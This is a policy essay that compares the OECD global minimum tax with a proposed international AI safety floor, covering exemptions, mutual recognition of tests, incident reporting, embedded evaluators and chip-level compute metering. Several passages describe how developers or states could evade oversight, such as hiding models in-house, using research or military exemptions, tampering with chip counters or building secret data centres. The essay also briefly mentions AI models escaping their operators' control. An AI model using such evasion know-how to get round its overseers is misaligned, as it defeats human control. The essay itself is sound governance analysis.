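Most frontier developers are American, so a similar exemption would weaken minimum AI safety standards more than it weakened the minimum tax. An American group with low-taxed profit in Ireland or Barbados still pays a domestic top-up tax there. But an American developer usually trains its models in the United States, which is then both the parent company's country and the host country. If other countries agreed not to enforce their safety rules against American developers, only American law would apply to most of the world's strongest models.

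Washington has used similar threats against foreign rules for technology companies. On 27 June 2025, a day before the G7 statement, Trump called off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, as The Edition's *G7 agrees to exempt US multinationals from global minimum tax* (2025) reported. Canada had expected the tax to raise Can$5.9 billion over five years. Within days it announced it would repeal the tax to help the trade talks, according to EY's *G7 releases statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two)* (2025).

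The threats soon extended from taxes to regulation. In August 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or digital regulations would face extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In December the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies and threatened fees or restrictions on European ones if it continued. The list of possible targets included Mistral, the French AI developer. Some proposals for a safety floor would withhold chips from countries that refuse to join, but the August threat shows that the United States could withhold them from countries that enforce such a floor.

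These threats do not always work. The United Kingdom's digital services tax has raised far more than the government forecast, and French lawmakers voted in October 2025 to raise the rate of theirs, according to Parker. The European Commission gained its power to fine AI developers on schedule in August 2026 and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October. Canada had more to lose than most countries because it sends most of its exports to the United States.

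### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced the dialogue on AI and the channel for incidents mentioned earlier. In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

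Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

An incident channel could be useful in an emergency, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. But nobody has described the guardrails, so they cannot serve as safety requirements, and neither government has accepted the other's tests. The talks are still a better starting point than a trade dispute, because both governments have now said publicly that AI needs limits.

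### Could other countries accept American rules as equivalent?

The side-by-side package is a form of mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's rules, tests or certificates as equal to its own. For AI, the EU might treat a model that meets American requirements as meeting European ones.

Mutual recognition of safety tests would save developers money. Suppose a set of tests costs €30 million. A developer selling in five markets would spend €150 million if each required its own tests, but only €30 million if each accepted the others' results. The United States would also have less reason to retaliate, because its own regulators would supervise its companies.

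Other countries would find it hard to accept American rules as equivalent today, because the federal commitments are voluntary and the state laws let each developer write its own safety framework. Negotiators could follow the tax package and write a test that the United States already passes, such as requiring developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. This would bring a small benefit if recognition ended when the rules got weaker, because developers that wanted to keep easy access to Europe would have a reason to defend the state laws, which Congress has considered overriding.

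A better test would ask whether American supervision works. The conditions in the tax package suggest some counterparts for AI.

| Condition in the tax package | Possible condition for AI |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax rate of at least 20% | Binding safety duties for every frontier developer |
| 15% minimum tax on accounting profit | Required tests for each serious risk, under fixed conditions |
| Tax on foreign profits | The same duties for models trained abroad |
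| No material risk of an overall rate below 15% | A regulator that can stop a release, and retests by foreign evaluators |
| Notice within three months after a change | Notice before a change takes effect |

The fourth row needs the most adaptation. Under the tax package, a country's eligibility depends on the tax rates of its multinational groups taken together and over time, so a few groups with low rates do not disqualify the country. Recognition of a country's AI safety standards would have to depend on every model passing, because careful developers cannot make up for a careless one.

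Foreign evaluators would not need to repeat every test. If they retested one recognised model in five, chosen at random, a developer that cut corners on five models would have about a 67% chance of facing at least one retest. But the retests would be useful only if they took place before release and American law allowed the evaluators access.

Aviation shows why such checks matter. Regulators around the world relied on American certification of Boeing aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing. European officials then did their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. Recognizing American certification had spared other regulators duplicate work for decades, but it also meant that one regulator's mistake spread to all the others.

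Recognition should also expire, perhaps every two years, unless the other countries renew it. Under the tax package, the exemption continues unless countries agree to change it, and the country that benefits can refuse. With an expiry date, the United States would have to show regularly that its supervision still worked. It would probably resist this, and a coalition that badly needed American models might give way.

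### If China asked for the same

China objected to the tax exemption by arguing that similar circumstances call for equal treatment. It could make the same argument about AI, claiming that its supervision is as good as American supervision because it already regulates some AI services and is planning a broader law.

The coalition would then have three choices. It could recognise both countries on easy terms, but foreign enforcement would cover only the few frontier developers based elsewhere. It could recognise the United States and refuse China under the same test, which would look like taking sides and give China a reason to stay out. Or it could set a stricter test that both countries might fail at first.

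The stricter test would be the most useful for safety but the hardest to defend against retaliation. China is unlikely to give foreign evaluators access to its model weights, and American developers guard theirs closely too. Evaluators could instead send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers, in a secure room in the host country if necessary. They would learn less than with full access, but both countries could accept the same procedure without handing over their models.

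Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes their models easier to check than most American ones. Anyone can download and test them without the Chinese government's permission. Because the models are already public by then, a bad result can only help people prepare for the harm. Repeated bad results would still be good evidence that China's supervision did not deserve recognition, and the coalition could apply the same standard to American models.

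## Exclusions, credits and the effects measured so far

The side-by-side package exempts groups based on where their parent company is located. The minimum tax also has exclusions that apply to groups from every country. These exclusions reduce the tax's revenue and have given governments new ways to compete.

### What the tax leaves out, and why

The substance exclusion exempts a return on payroll and tangible assets, so that countries can still reward companies for real operations. According to EUbusiness, it also concentrates the tax on profit that is easier to shift, such as profit from patents and other intangible assets. For fiscal years that begin in 2026, the exclusion equals 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of tangible assets, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021). Both percentages fall slowly until 2028, then faster, and reach 5% in 2033.

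The exclusion gives groups a small incentive to hire. In a country with no corporate tax, a group that spends another €1 million on wages in 2026 exempts €94,000 of profit from the minimum tax and saves 15% of that, or €14,100. In 2033 the same wages would save it €7,500.

The rules also exclude profit from international shipping. Ships are expensive and last for decades, and many countries already tax shipping companies under separate systems, often by the size of their ships instead of their profit. The exclusion preserves this practice, even though there is a real risk that countries will undercut each other, since a shipowner can register a ship in almost any country.

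According to the Council of the EU, the tax excludes governments, international organisations and non-profit organisations because they generally don't run businesses and often pay no tax at home. The OECD says pension funds are excluded because taxing a fund would add another layer of tax between an investment and the people who own it. Both exclusions cover only the body itself, so if a government fund controls a multinational hotel group, the hotels still owe the tax.

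Finally, a group can ignore a country where it has little revenue and an average annual profit of less than €1 million. The top-up tax lost there averages less than €150,000 a year, which may not justify the cost of a full calculation.

### Why a refundable credit beats a tax cut

A government that wants to reward a company for research can cut the company's tax bill or give it a refundable tax credit. If the company owes too little tax to use the whole credit, the government pays the rest in cash. The minimum tax treats such a credit as income, much like a grant, if the government must pay it within a set period. It treats credits that companies can sell to one another in a similar way.

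Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country and pays €15 million in tax there. The government then decides to give it €5 million. The table leaves out the substance exclusion and shows amounts in millions of euros.

| Form of support | Tax counted | Profit counted | Effective rate | Top-up tax | Support the group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax cut | 10 | 100 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| Refundable credit | 15 | 105 | 14.3% | 0.75 | 4.25 |
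| Qualifying incentive, from 2026 | 10 + 5 | 100 | 15% | 0 | 5 |

The tax cut and the credit each cost the government €5 million before any top-up tax. The group loses all of the tax cut to the top-up tax but keeps 85% of the credit, because the tax cut reduces the tax by a third while the credit increases the profit by only a twentieth.

The last row shows the effect of a rule, added by the Inclusive Framework in January 2026, that lets a group treat certain incentives as if they were tax it had paid. PwC notes that this can be better for a group than the treatment of refundable credits, and that groups may choose it for those credits too. The incentive must depend on what the company spends or on how many physical goods it produces in the country. According to the law firm Weil, the OECD's reason was that incentives tied to real activity are less open to profit shifting.

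The new rule caps the amount a group can count as tax, normally at 5.5% of payroll or of depreciation, whichever is larger, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). To count the full €5 million, the group in the example would need a payroll or yearly depreciation of about €91 million. With a payroll of €20 million and less depreciation than that, it could count only €1.1 million.

Wolters Kluwer calls the change a "fundamental departure" from the earlier treatment of incentives. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for corporate transparency, objects that it weakens the tax for all companies and mostly helps rich countries, which have larger payrolls and more factories. The cap supports that objection because it rises with wages. A factory with 1,000 workers paid €50,000 each can shelter up to €2.75 million of incentives, but if they were paid €5,000 each, the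 limit would be €275,000 unless the factory's depreciation was higher.

### Tax rates have stopped falling

Koch and colleagues' figures on corporate tax rates show a change of direction around the time of the 2021 agreement.

| Average statutory rate | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 24.72% | 23.33% | 24.15% |
| G7 countries | 31.52% | 26.99% | 29.06% |
| Countries outside the OECD | 22.90% | 21.99% | 22.12% |
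| Tax havens | 13.49% | 13.27% | 14.62% |

The smallest low-tax economies raised their rates the most. Among countries that charged less than 15% in 2021, those with a GDP below $10 billion raised their average rate from 3.35% to 5.97%, while the larger ones raised theirs only from 8.50% to 9.06%. Ireland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Qatar kept their old rates and added a domestic top-up tax. Some high-tax countries continued to cut their rates. Of the 111 that charged more than 25% in 2021, 19 had lowered their rate by 2025 and five had raised it.

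Koch and colleagues warn that governments also needed money after the pandemic, so the agreement may not have caused the change. The United Kingdom, for example, announced the increase in its corporate tax rate from 19% to 25% in March 2021, seven months before the agreement. That increase alone accounts for about 0.9 points of the 2.1-point rise in the G7 average.

Statutory rates can also be much higher than the rates actually paid. Malta has charged 35% throughout, but shareholders can reclaim up to six-sevenths of the tax, which leaves as little as 5%. In September 2025 it offered companies a final rate of 15% without refunds. That could end the 5% rate while the statutory rate stays at 35%.

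### Competition has moved into credits

Singapore used to attract multinationals with reduced rates and special tax zones. It now has a 15% domestic top-up tax and has redesigned several incentives as refundable credits. The government promised more such changes in its 2026 budget. Bermuda passed a law on tax credits in the year its corporate tax began. One credit, aimed mainly at multinational insurers, depends on how many people a company employs and how much it spends on the island.

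Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel and the Netherlands among the other countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to suit the minimum tax. They also report that American investment in Singapore grew by 77% between 2020 and 2024, though they don't attribute this to the tax alone. Singapore's top-up tax began only in 2025, so the figure provides little evidence about the effects of the new credits.

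*Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026), a Bloomberg Tax opinion piece by a trade union's head of tax, calls such places "soft tax havens". They charge about 15% and give part of the money back. They are only partly comparable to the old havens, because a mailbox company with no staff got the full benefit of a zero rate but would get little from a credit based on employment.

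Poorer countries find it harder to compete this way. They have often relied on tax holidays, which exempt a new investor's profit for some years and require no payment from the treasury. The minimum tax can take back most of that benefit. A refundable credit would survive, but the government needs cash to pay it and officials to check claims.

### What happened in the first year

In July 2026 the OECD published its first study of how companies had responded, *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, 2026). It compared groups with revenue just above €750 million, which the tax covers, with groups just below, which it does not. The two sets are similar in size, so other events in 2024 should have affected both in much the same way.

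Suppose the average effective tax rate rose from 20% to 22% in the covered groups, and from 20% to 20.3% in the others. The 0.3-point rise probably has nothing to do with the minimum tax, so the estimated effect is 2 minus 0.3, or 1.7 percentage points. Economists call this method difference in differences.

*Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026), a critical commentary by the Cato Institute's director of tax policy, reports that the actual estimate was also 1.7 points. The study found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. Thomas reported for Reuters that it put first-year revenue at €79–109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of global corporate tax receipts.

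That sum is an uncertain estimate. The researchers derived it from the rise in effective tax rates, not from what tax authorities had collected, and a group with revenue of €800 million may respond differently from one a hundred times larger. The study also covers only 2024, before any country applied the backstop and before the exemption for American groups.

The OECD published model estimates at the same time, and they are easy to confuse with the measured effects. The model compares a world with the minimum tax to a hypothetical one without it. Its results are predictions, and OECD (2026) says the predicted effects may take time to appear.

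| | Estimated from 2024 company data | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rates | Up 1.7 points for covered groups | Up 2.8 to 3.7 points in the average country |
| Extra corporate tax revenue worldwide | 2.4% to 3.4% | 3.2% to 5.4% a year |
| Profit shifting | Not among the outcomes studied | Down 22.6% to 44.6% |

Nobody has yet measured a fall in profit shifting, which the tax was mainly meant to reduce. Less profit shifting could explain the higher effective tax rates, but rates would also rise if companies shifted as much profit as before and paid 15% on it in a haven.

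Some company accounts also suggest modest effects. The Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and ICBC told investors that they expected no material effect on their tax bills. The carmaker BYD set aside about €1.2 million for 2024, or about 0.02% of its profit.

### The shortfall against the forecasts

The OECD had led governments to expect more. In January 2023 it forecast about $220 billion a year, or 9% of global corporate tax revenue, according to International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*. The OECD's *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024) lowered the forecast to $155–192 billion, or 6.5% to 8.1%.

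Michel says the first-year revenue was about a third of the 2023 forecast, which is right if both are measured as shares of corporate tax revenue. In dollars, it was 41% to 56% of the forecast, because companies now pay much more corporate tax in total than in 2018, the year of the data behind the forecast. The first year is also an unfair test because many countries had not started to apply the tax. But the OECD's own new model predicts that the tax will raise 3.2% to 5.4% of corporate tax revenue, so the older forecasts look too high even for the long run.

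The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, came closer in October 2023, when it predicted that loopholes would cut the minimum tax's revenue from nearly 10% of corporate tax receipts to less than 5% (Fortune, 2023).

Michel also expects investment to fall later, and calculates a drop of about 8% by applying other economists' estimates to a rise of 1.7 points. Companies plan factories years ahead, so a decline could easily be absent from the first year's data. However, Michel accepts that the tax falls most heavily on profit from intangible assets, so estimates based on taxes that hit factories harder may overstate the drop.

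Effective tax rates rose most in groups that were subject to a parent-country rule at home, and Michel concludes that each country could have taxed its own multinationals without a global OECD agreement. Some could have, but a country that did so alone would have put its companies at a disadvantage and given them a reason to move their headquarters.

### Which exemptions would an AI safety floor face?

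The substance exclusion exempts profit that companies can't easily shift, so it does little to undermine the minimum tax's purpose. Similarly, an exemption from a safety floor should cover only models that pose little danger. Judging by existing laws, governments and developers would probably ask for exemptions for military use, research, small developers, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and internal use.

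An exemption for **military use** would be the hardest to refuse. Governments don't want foreigners to know what their armed forces can do, and the AI Act already exempts military use. Yet military systems may be among the most dangerous, since an army may want the capabilities that a safety test looks for. Developers would also have a reason to move work into defence contracts, because a company could train a general-purpose model for a defence ministry, skip the tests, and later sell a civilian version.

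The treatment of government funds suggests a narrower exemption. The tax exempts a government fund but still applies to a hotel group that the fund controls. A safety floor could likewise exempt a defence ministry's use of a model on its own computers, but still require the company that trained the model to test it first. The ministry could keep its later changes secret. The floor would still not cover a state laboratory that trains its own models, and only an arms-control agreement is likely to do so.

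Most **research** is harmless, and the AI Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. This protects, for example, a university group that studies how a small model handles grammar. But such a model would be far below any threshold for frontier developers, so it wouldn't need the exemption. The exemption would instead benefit developers who train very large models and describe the work as research. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. If research were exempt, developers would call a model experimental for as long as they could, or train it at a friendly institute. A safety floor would probably work better without a research exemption above its threshold.

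Small developers have the best practical case for an exemption, because a set of tests costing €30 million would ruin most of them. But their models can still be very dangerous, and an exemption would encourage investors to back many small laboratories instead of one large one.

A cheap screening test would be safer than a full exemption. If 200 small developers each spent €100,000 on screening, the total would be €20 million, compared with €6 billion for full tests. Only developers whose models gave a worrying result would need further testing. Screening can still miss dangerous models. If four of the 200 models were dangerous and the test had a 90% chance of catching each one, it would miss at least one about a third of the time.

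**Open-weight models** attract sympathy because outsiders can study them and poorer countries can use them. The great majority are weak or highly specialised, but exempting the strongest ones would remove the tests where a mistake cannot be undone. It would also tempt developers to publish a model to avoid the tests and then earn money by running it for customers. The AI Act sensibly spares free and open-source models some of the paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to fall under the additional safety duties.

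**Internal use** prevents the public from misusing a model, but the model could still be stolen or escape its operators' control, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. If internal use were exempt, developers would keep their strongest models in-house for longer and use them to build the next ones, out of regulators' sight. A developer could reasonably postpone tests of public misuse until shortly before release, but it should test for loss of control before its own staff start to rely on the model.

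Governments could also copy Singapore by keeping the rule and refunding the cost of complying with it. A host country might pay a developer's €30 million testing bill to attract the company. Such refunds weaken the minimum tax by returning part of the payment, but they are harmless for safety because the developer has still run the tests. However, a refund granted only if the regulator finds nothing wrong would give both the developer and the regulator a reason to overlook a bad result.

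### Why nobody could repeat the OECD's study for AI

The OECD could study the minimum tax after one year because many companies have revenue close to €750 million, and all of them report their profit and tax annually. The effects of AI safety standards would be harder to measure because there are perhaps a dozen or two frontier developers, and the outcome that matters most is a disaster that may never happen.

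Suppose a safety floor cuts each of ten developers' chance of a serious incident in a given year from 10% to 5%. The chance of a year with no serious incidents would rise from 35% to 60%. A single year's record would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the floor worked.

Researchers would need about 430 yearly observations of developers subject to the floor, and as many of developers not subject to it, to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 5% by the usual statistical standards. With ten developers in each group, collecting these observations would take 43 years.

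Even then the groups would not be comparable. A company with revenue of €740 million is much like one with €760 million, but a developer below a compute threshold usually has weaker models than one above it. If it has fewer incidents, that may be because its models can do less. Both groups also change too quickly to isolate the effect of the rules. A developer's 2028 models will differ from its 2026 models in many other ways, and a developer outside the floor may run the same tests anyway because its customers expect them.

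If a floor requires developers to report incidents, the number on record will probably rise in the floor's first year, because regulators will hear about cases that companies used to keep quiet. Readers could mistake this increase for evidence that the floor had made AI more dangerous.

### What researchers could measure instead

Researchers could still find out whether a floor changes what developers do by recording what share of new models went through every required test before release, how long developers took to fix problems they found, and how many hours a skilled tester needed to get around a model's safeguards. These measures are not the same as safety, but they all respond to a floor within months.

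A coalition that wants to measure the effects of AI safety rules would need to start before the rules take effect. The OECD's researchers had company accounts from before 2024 to compare with. Hardly any such records exist for AI safety tests, and developers change their methods so often that old results may be useless. The coalition could ask independent evaluators to run a fixed set of tests on current models, then repeat those tests every year alongside newer tests.

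If countries adopted the floor at different times, researchers could also compare developers in the early countries with those in the late ones. The comparison would be of limited use while most frontier developers are in two countries. It might work better for the rules for cloud companies, since there are more of them and they operate in more places.

Random retests would give the cleanest evidence. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and foreign evaluators retest eight, chosen by lot. If they find that developers missed a dangerous capability in two of the eight, the best estimate for all 40 is 25%. With so few retests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 60%. That range is too wide to tell whether the floor had improved on the year before, but even the low end would mean that developers had released two models with dangerous capabilities they had missed.

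Governments' behaviour is easier to track because laws are public. Koch and colleagues compared 223 tax systems and could see competition moving from rates to credits within a few years. A similar survey of AI laws could record each new exemption, who asked for it and which developers then used it. If three host countries widened their research exemptions soon after a minimum standard took effect, researchers could see where competition had moved without waiting 43 years.

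## Reporting, peer review and the speed of rule changes

Under the minimum tax, a country often gives up its claim to a top-up tax because another country comes first in the fixed order. Before doing so, it needs to know that the other country has suitable rules and applies them. For this it relies on a standard return that every covered group files, and on a review of each country's law by the other members.

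### One return for many countries

The return has two parts. The first describes the group's structure and summarises how the rules apply to it. The second gives the detailed calculation, with a section for each country where the group operates.

By default, each company in the group files the return with its own tax authority, so a group in 40 countries might file it 40 times. Under an agreement that the OECD published in January 2025, the group can file once, usually in the parent company's country, and that country's tax authority passes the information on. By the end of May 2026, 36 countries and territories had signed the agreement, according to Regfollower.

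Most countries receive only the parts they need. The parent's country gets everything if it applies the parent-country rule or the backstop. A low-tax country that has only a domestic top-up tax gets a description of the group's structure and the section on its own territory. In the earlier example, that country could check the €9.7 million it collects but would not see the group's calculations for other countries.

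If a tax authority suspects a mistake in a return, it can alert the authority that received the return, which must obtain a correction if it agrees there is a mistake. Countries can immediately stop sending returns to a country that fails to keep them confidential.

Groups had to file their first returns, for 2024, by 30 June 2026. Some countries were late setting up their exchange arrangements, so the governments agreed to waive penalties for groups that filed on time in any of 33 places with a working system, according to RegFollower (2026). A country that has not received the information by 31 December can still demand its own copy and may impose penalties. The first exchanges are due this month, so there is little evidence yet of how well the system works.

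### How a national law qualifies

Suppose the parent company in the example pays the €9.7 million to its own government under the parent-country rule. Countries with the backstop can also collect it unless that rule is "qualified", a condition that domestic top-up taxes must meet too. If the rule is not qualified, the group could have to pay twice.

If 50 countries each checked all the others' laws, they would need 2,450 reviews. The OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) explains that a common review is more efficient and treats countries equally. The review compares each country's law with the model rules, and members then monitor how the country applies its law.

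Members could not finish these reviews before the tax began, so for now they rely on self-certification. A government describes the main features of its law, or even of a draft, and certifies that it is consistent with the common rules. Any member can ask questions, even if it has not adopted the tax. If the answers are unsatisfactory, members can refuse qualified status by "consensus minus one", so a single objection, such as one from the country under review, cannot block the refusal. If another member also objects, the country keeps its status for the time being and can expect an early full review.

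The OECD publishes a record of the laws that have passed this first stage. In May 2026 it listed parent-country rules in 44 jurisdictions and domestic top-up taxes in 50, according to RegFollower. Kenya, which refused to sign the 2021 deal, had just joined the list for its top-up tax. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* states that a law missing from the list has not necessarily failed, because the process may not have started or finished. The list is therefore a poor guide to which laws are defective.

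A law that fails the full review loses its status only for future years. Other countries do not reopen earlier years, and a group's current financial year usually stays protected too. This gives companies certainty, but it also lets a government gain several years of recognition by describing its own law generously.

The full reviews are also late. The OECD expected them to start within two years of a law taking effect, or by January 2026 for the first laws. In April, members still had to write the terms and method, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Previews Peer Review Process for Global Minimum Tax Laws* (2026). EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026) reported that members expected to begin the reviews in the second half of the year.

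The global minimum tax has little provision for settling disputes. If authorities disagree about how to apply the exchange agreement, it offers only consultations. If these fail, the authority that asked for them reports that there was no result. Older tax treaties have procedures for resolving double taxation, but these treaties mostly bind pairs of countries and may not cover a top-up tax.

### Changing the rules without a treaty

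Countries that adopt the minimum tax agree in advance to follow later guidance from the Inclusive Framework. The OECD says this guidance "supplements or replaces paragraphs" in the official commentary. The commentary published in May 2026 combined almost four years of guidance, according to Regfollower.

Some of these changes are tiny. After the January 2026 package, a group with a 53-week financial year could lose its temporary protection from the backstop before its new exemption started. Members closed the gap with guidance in May. The package itself was also guidance, as EY notes. Members therefore used the same procedure for this small fix as for the exemption for American groups, the largest political concession in the tax's history.

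Countries often have to put guidance into national law before it applies. An OECD official said a country could take up to a year to do this for the January package, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026). The Isle of Man has made later changes easier. A June 2026 order lets its treasury recognise other countries' exemptions, according to OECD Pillars, a website that tracks the tax.

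### What the tax could build on

The return starts from a group's audited accounts. Tax authorities also had experience exchanging similar information. In January 2016, countries began signing an agreement to share large companies' country-by-country reports, according to OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2026). OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) is the ninth annual review of that system and covers 142 countries and territories. It checks their laws, how they exchange reports and whether they keep the reports confidential.

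Cooperation on bank accounts is larger still. A 172-member forum reported in December 2025 that tax authorities had exchanged information on 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to Regfollower. When the minimum tax arrived, officials already had secure channels, a confidentiality treaty and contacts abroad.

AI regulators have much less to start from. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries up to August 2026. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability.

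| Method | In place in late 2026 | Not yet in force, or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Legal duties in the EU and California | A common form and routine exchange between countries |
| Outside audits | Voluntary promises by six American companies | Yearly audits under Illinois law from 2028 |
| Government evaluators | British tests by agreement; EU power to demand access | Evaluators stationed inside companies |
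| Shared tests | Joint testing by national institutes | A duty to accept another country's results |
| Hardware checks | Cloud billing records and power meters | Chips that securely count their own operations |

### Incident reports and audits

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A tax authority notices a missing return because every covered group owes one each year. But even under a good reporting law, an AI regulator that receives no incident reports cannot tell whether nothing happened or the developer kept quiet. A safety floor could require a senior manager to sign a statement about incidents every three months, even when there is nothing to report, so that hiding an incident would mean signing a false statement.

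The reports may contain dangerous information. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital through an unknown software flaw, a full account could help criminals repeat the attack. Countries could divide the report as they divide the tax return. All of them would learn which model was involved and what kind of harm it did, but at first only those that had to repair the flaw would get the technical details. Cutting off a country that leaks would be less effective than in tax, because doing so could not make the leaked information secret again.

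Outside audits are about to become more common. The six companies in the White House accord must hire outside auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first auditors will start work without knowing those standards.

A financial auditor compares a company's figures with bank statements and established accounting rules. An AI auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests in its safety framework and acted on the results, but has no agreed way to decide whether those tests were good enough. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to be too critical. A regulator could instead assign auditors and charge developers for the audits.

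### Evaluators inside companies, and too few of them

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only because developers agree to it. The European AI Office has the legal power to demand access. Neither arrangement places government staff permanently inside a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories as part of new legislation.

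American bank regulators already keep examiners in the largest banks. An AI evaluator who worked at a developer every day could see models that the company uses internally and ask about a worrying result before the company releases a model. But the evaluator would also learn valuable training methods and might later take a job with a rival. Spending years among the developer's staff could also make the evaluator too sympathetic to them.

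This arrangement also does little to reassure other countries. An American official inside an American laboratory reports to the US government, which may want to keep a dangerous capability secret because its armed forces could use it. Other governments would find foreign evaluators more convincing, but the host country could suspect them of spying.

There are also too few qualified evaluators. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year and a thorough evaluation takes one person a year. Five countries that each tested every model would need 200 evaluators. If they divided the models and accepted one another's results, they would need 40, which is still slightly more than the AI Office's 36.

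The American government has promoted an international network of AI safety institutes that test frontier models together, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The organisation's 2026 report calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that they can compare and review the results. These are steps towards mutual recognition of tests, but no agreement seems to oblige a government to accept another's result for a frontier model.

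Mutual recognition would also remove a second chance to find a problem. If each of two institutes misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. Countries could reasonably accept each other's results on routine tests and still have two institutes test each model for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

### What chips can reveal

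Governments that do not trust each other's evaluators might prefer to check the hardware. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of doing this and rated how ready each was for use. The methods that an international treaty would need most are the least developed. For now, regulators in the EU and the UK depend on developers' own figures for training compute, as American regulators did under President Biden's cancelled order.

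Some simpler methods already work. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated, but no one has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

Even 95% accuracy produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It would find 19 of the 20 runs but also flag 49 other jobs, such as climate simulations. If the country allowed inspections, an inspector could investigate all 68.

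A chip that counted its own operations would give better evidence. One design puts as many as 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Each block would allow a licensed amount of computation and then stop the chip. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This design is easier to protect physically, but someone who defeated that one processor would defeat the whole system.

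The H100 already has counters that record its operations. Using them would be the cheapest option, but their makers designed them to find faults, and a determined user could probably tamper with them.

Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering visible, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. This seems realistic for a company, which would have to explain a broken seal to its regulator. A state could refuse to explain, but other governments would at least have a warning. A state could also build a secret data centre with older chips. Infrared images may reveal such a site by its heat without the state's permission, though they cannot show what the computers are doing.

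Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the meters. The meters, like a cloud company's records, also would not show whether the developer had tested the model.

### Five years against 3.6 months

The global minimum tax was proposed in January 2019 and first applied in January 2024, about five years later. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

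The table shows how much that length would grow during different stages of the tax if it kept doubling at the same rate.

| Stage of the tax | Time taken | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 package to the 53-week correction | About 4.4 months | 2.3 times |
| New guidance to national law, at the slow end | 12 months | 10 times |
| End of the 2024 financial year to the exchange deadline | 24 months | 100 times |
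| First proposal to first application | 60 months | 100,000 times |

The last figure is not a forecast, because METR's measure would stop making sense long before a 100,000-fold increase. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and 100,000 times that is more than a thousand years of full-time work. A model that can work twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous.

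Even the shorter periods are worrying, because a test designed for models that work alone for three hours may reveal little about one that can work for 30 hours, and at METR's rate that change takes a year. If a country waited as long to learn about an AI incident as tax authorities wait for their first returns, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

Some of the delays to the minimum tax were political, and governments moved faster when they wanted to. For example, they turned the G7's promise to American companies into an agreed package in about six months.

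### What to put in the treaty

Governments could use a treaty to set the minimum safety standards that should outlast any particular model, and leave the rest to a technical body.

| Fix by treaty | Leave to technical guidance |
|---|---|
| The duty to test before release and report incidents | The tasks, time and tools in each test |
| The list of serious risks | The results that require stronger safeguards |
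| Evaluators' right of access and duty of secrecy | Procedures for secure testing |
| Which kinds of developer the floor covers | Rules for counting compute and spending |
| What happens when a country fails a review | Report forms and methods of review |

Thresholds should be set partly by treaty and partly by the technical body. The treaty could set a starting level of compute or spending and let the body lower it within limits, for instance if smaller developers began to produce dangerous models.

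The technical body should not need every member's consent for each change. Under the tax, members agree on guidance by consensus, which allowed Estonia to hold up the January package. An AI body could adopt a new test unless a third of its members objected within 30 days. It could then update a test over the objection of the country that hosts the largest developers, although that country might refuse to apply it.

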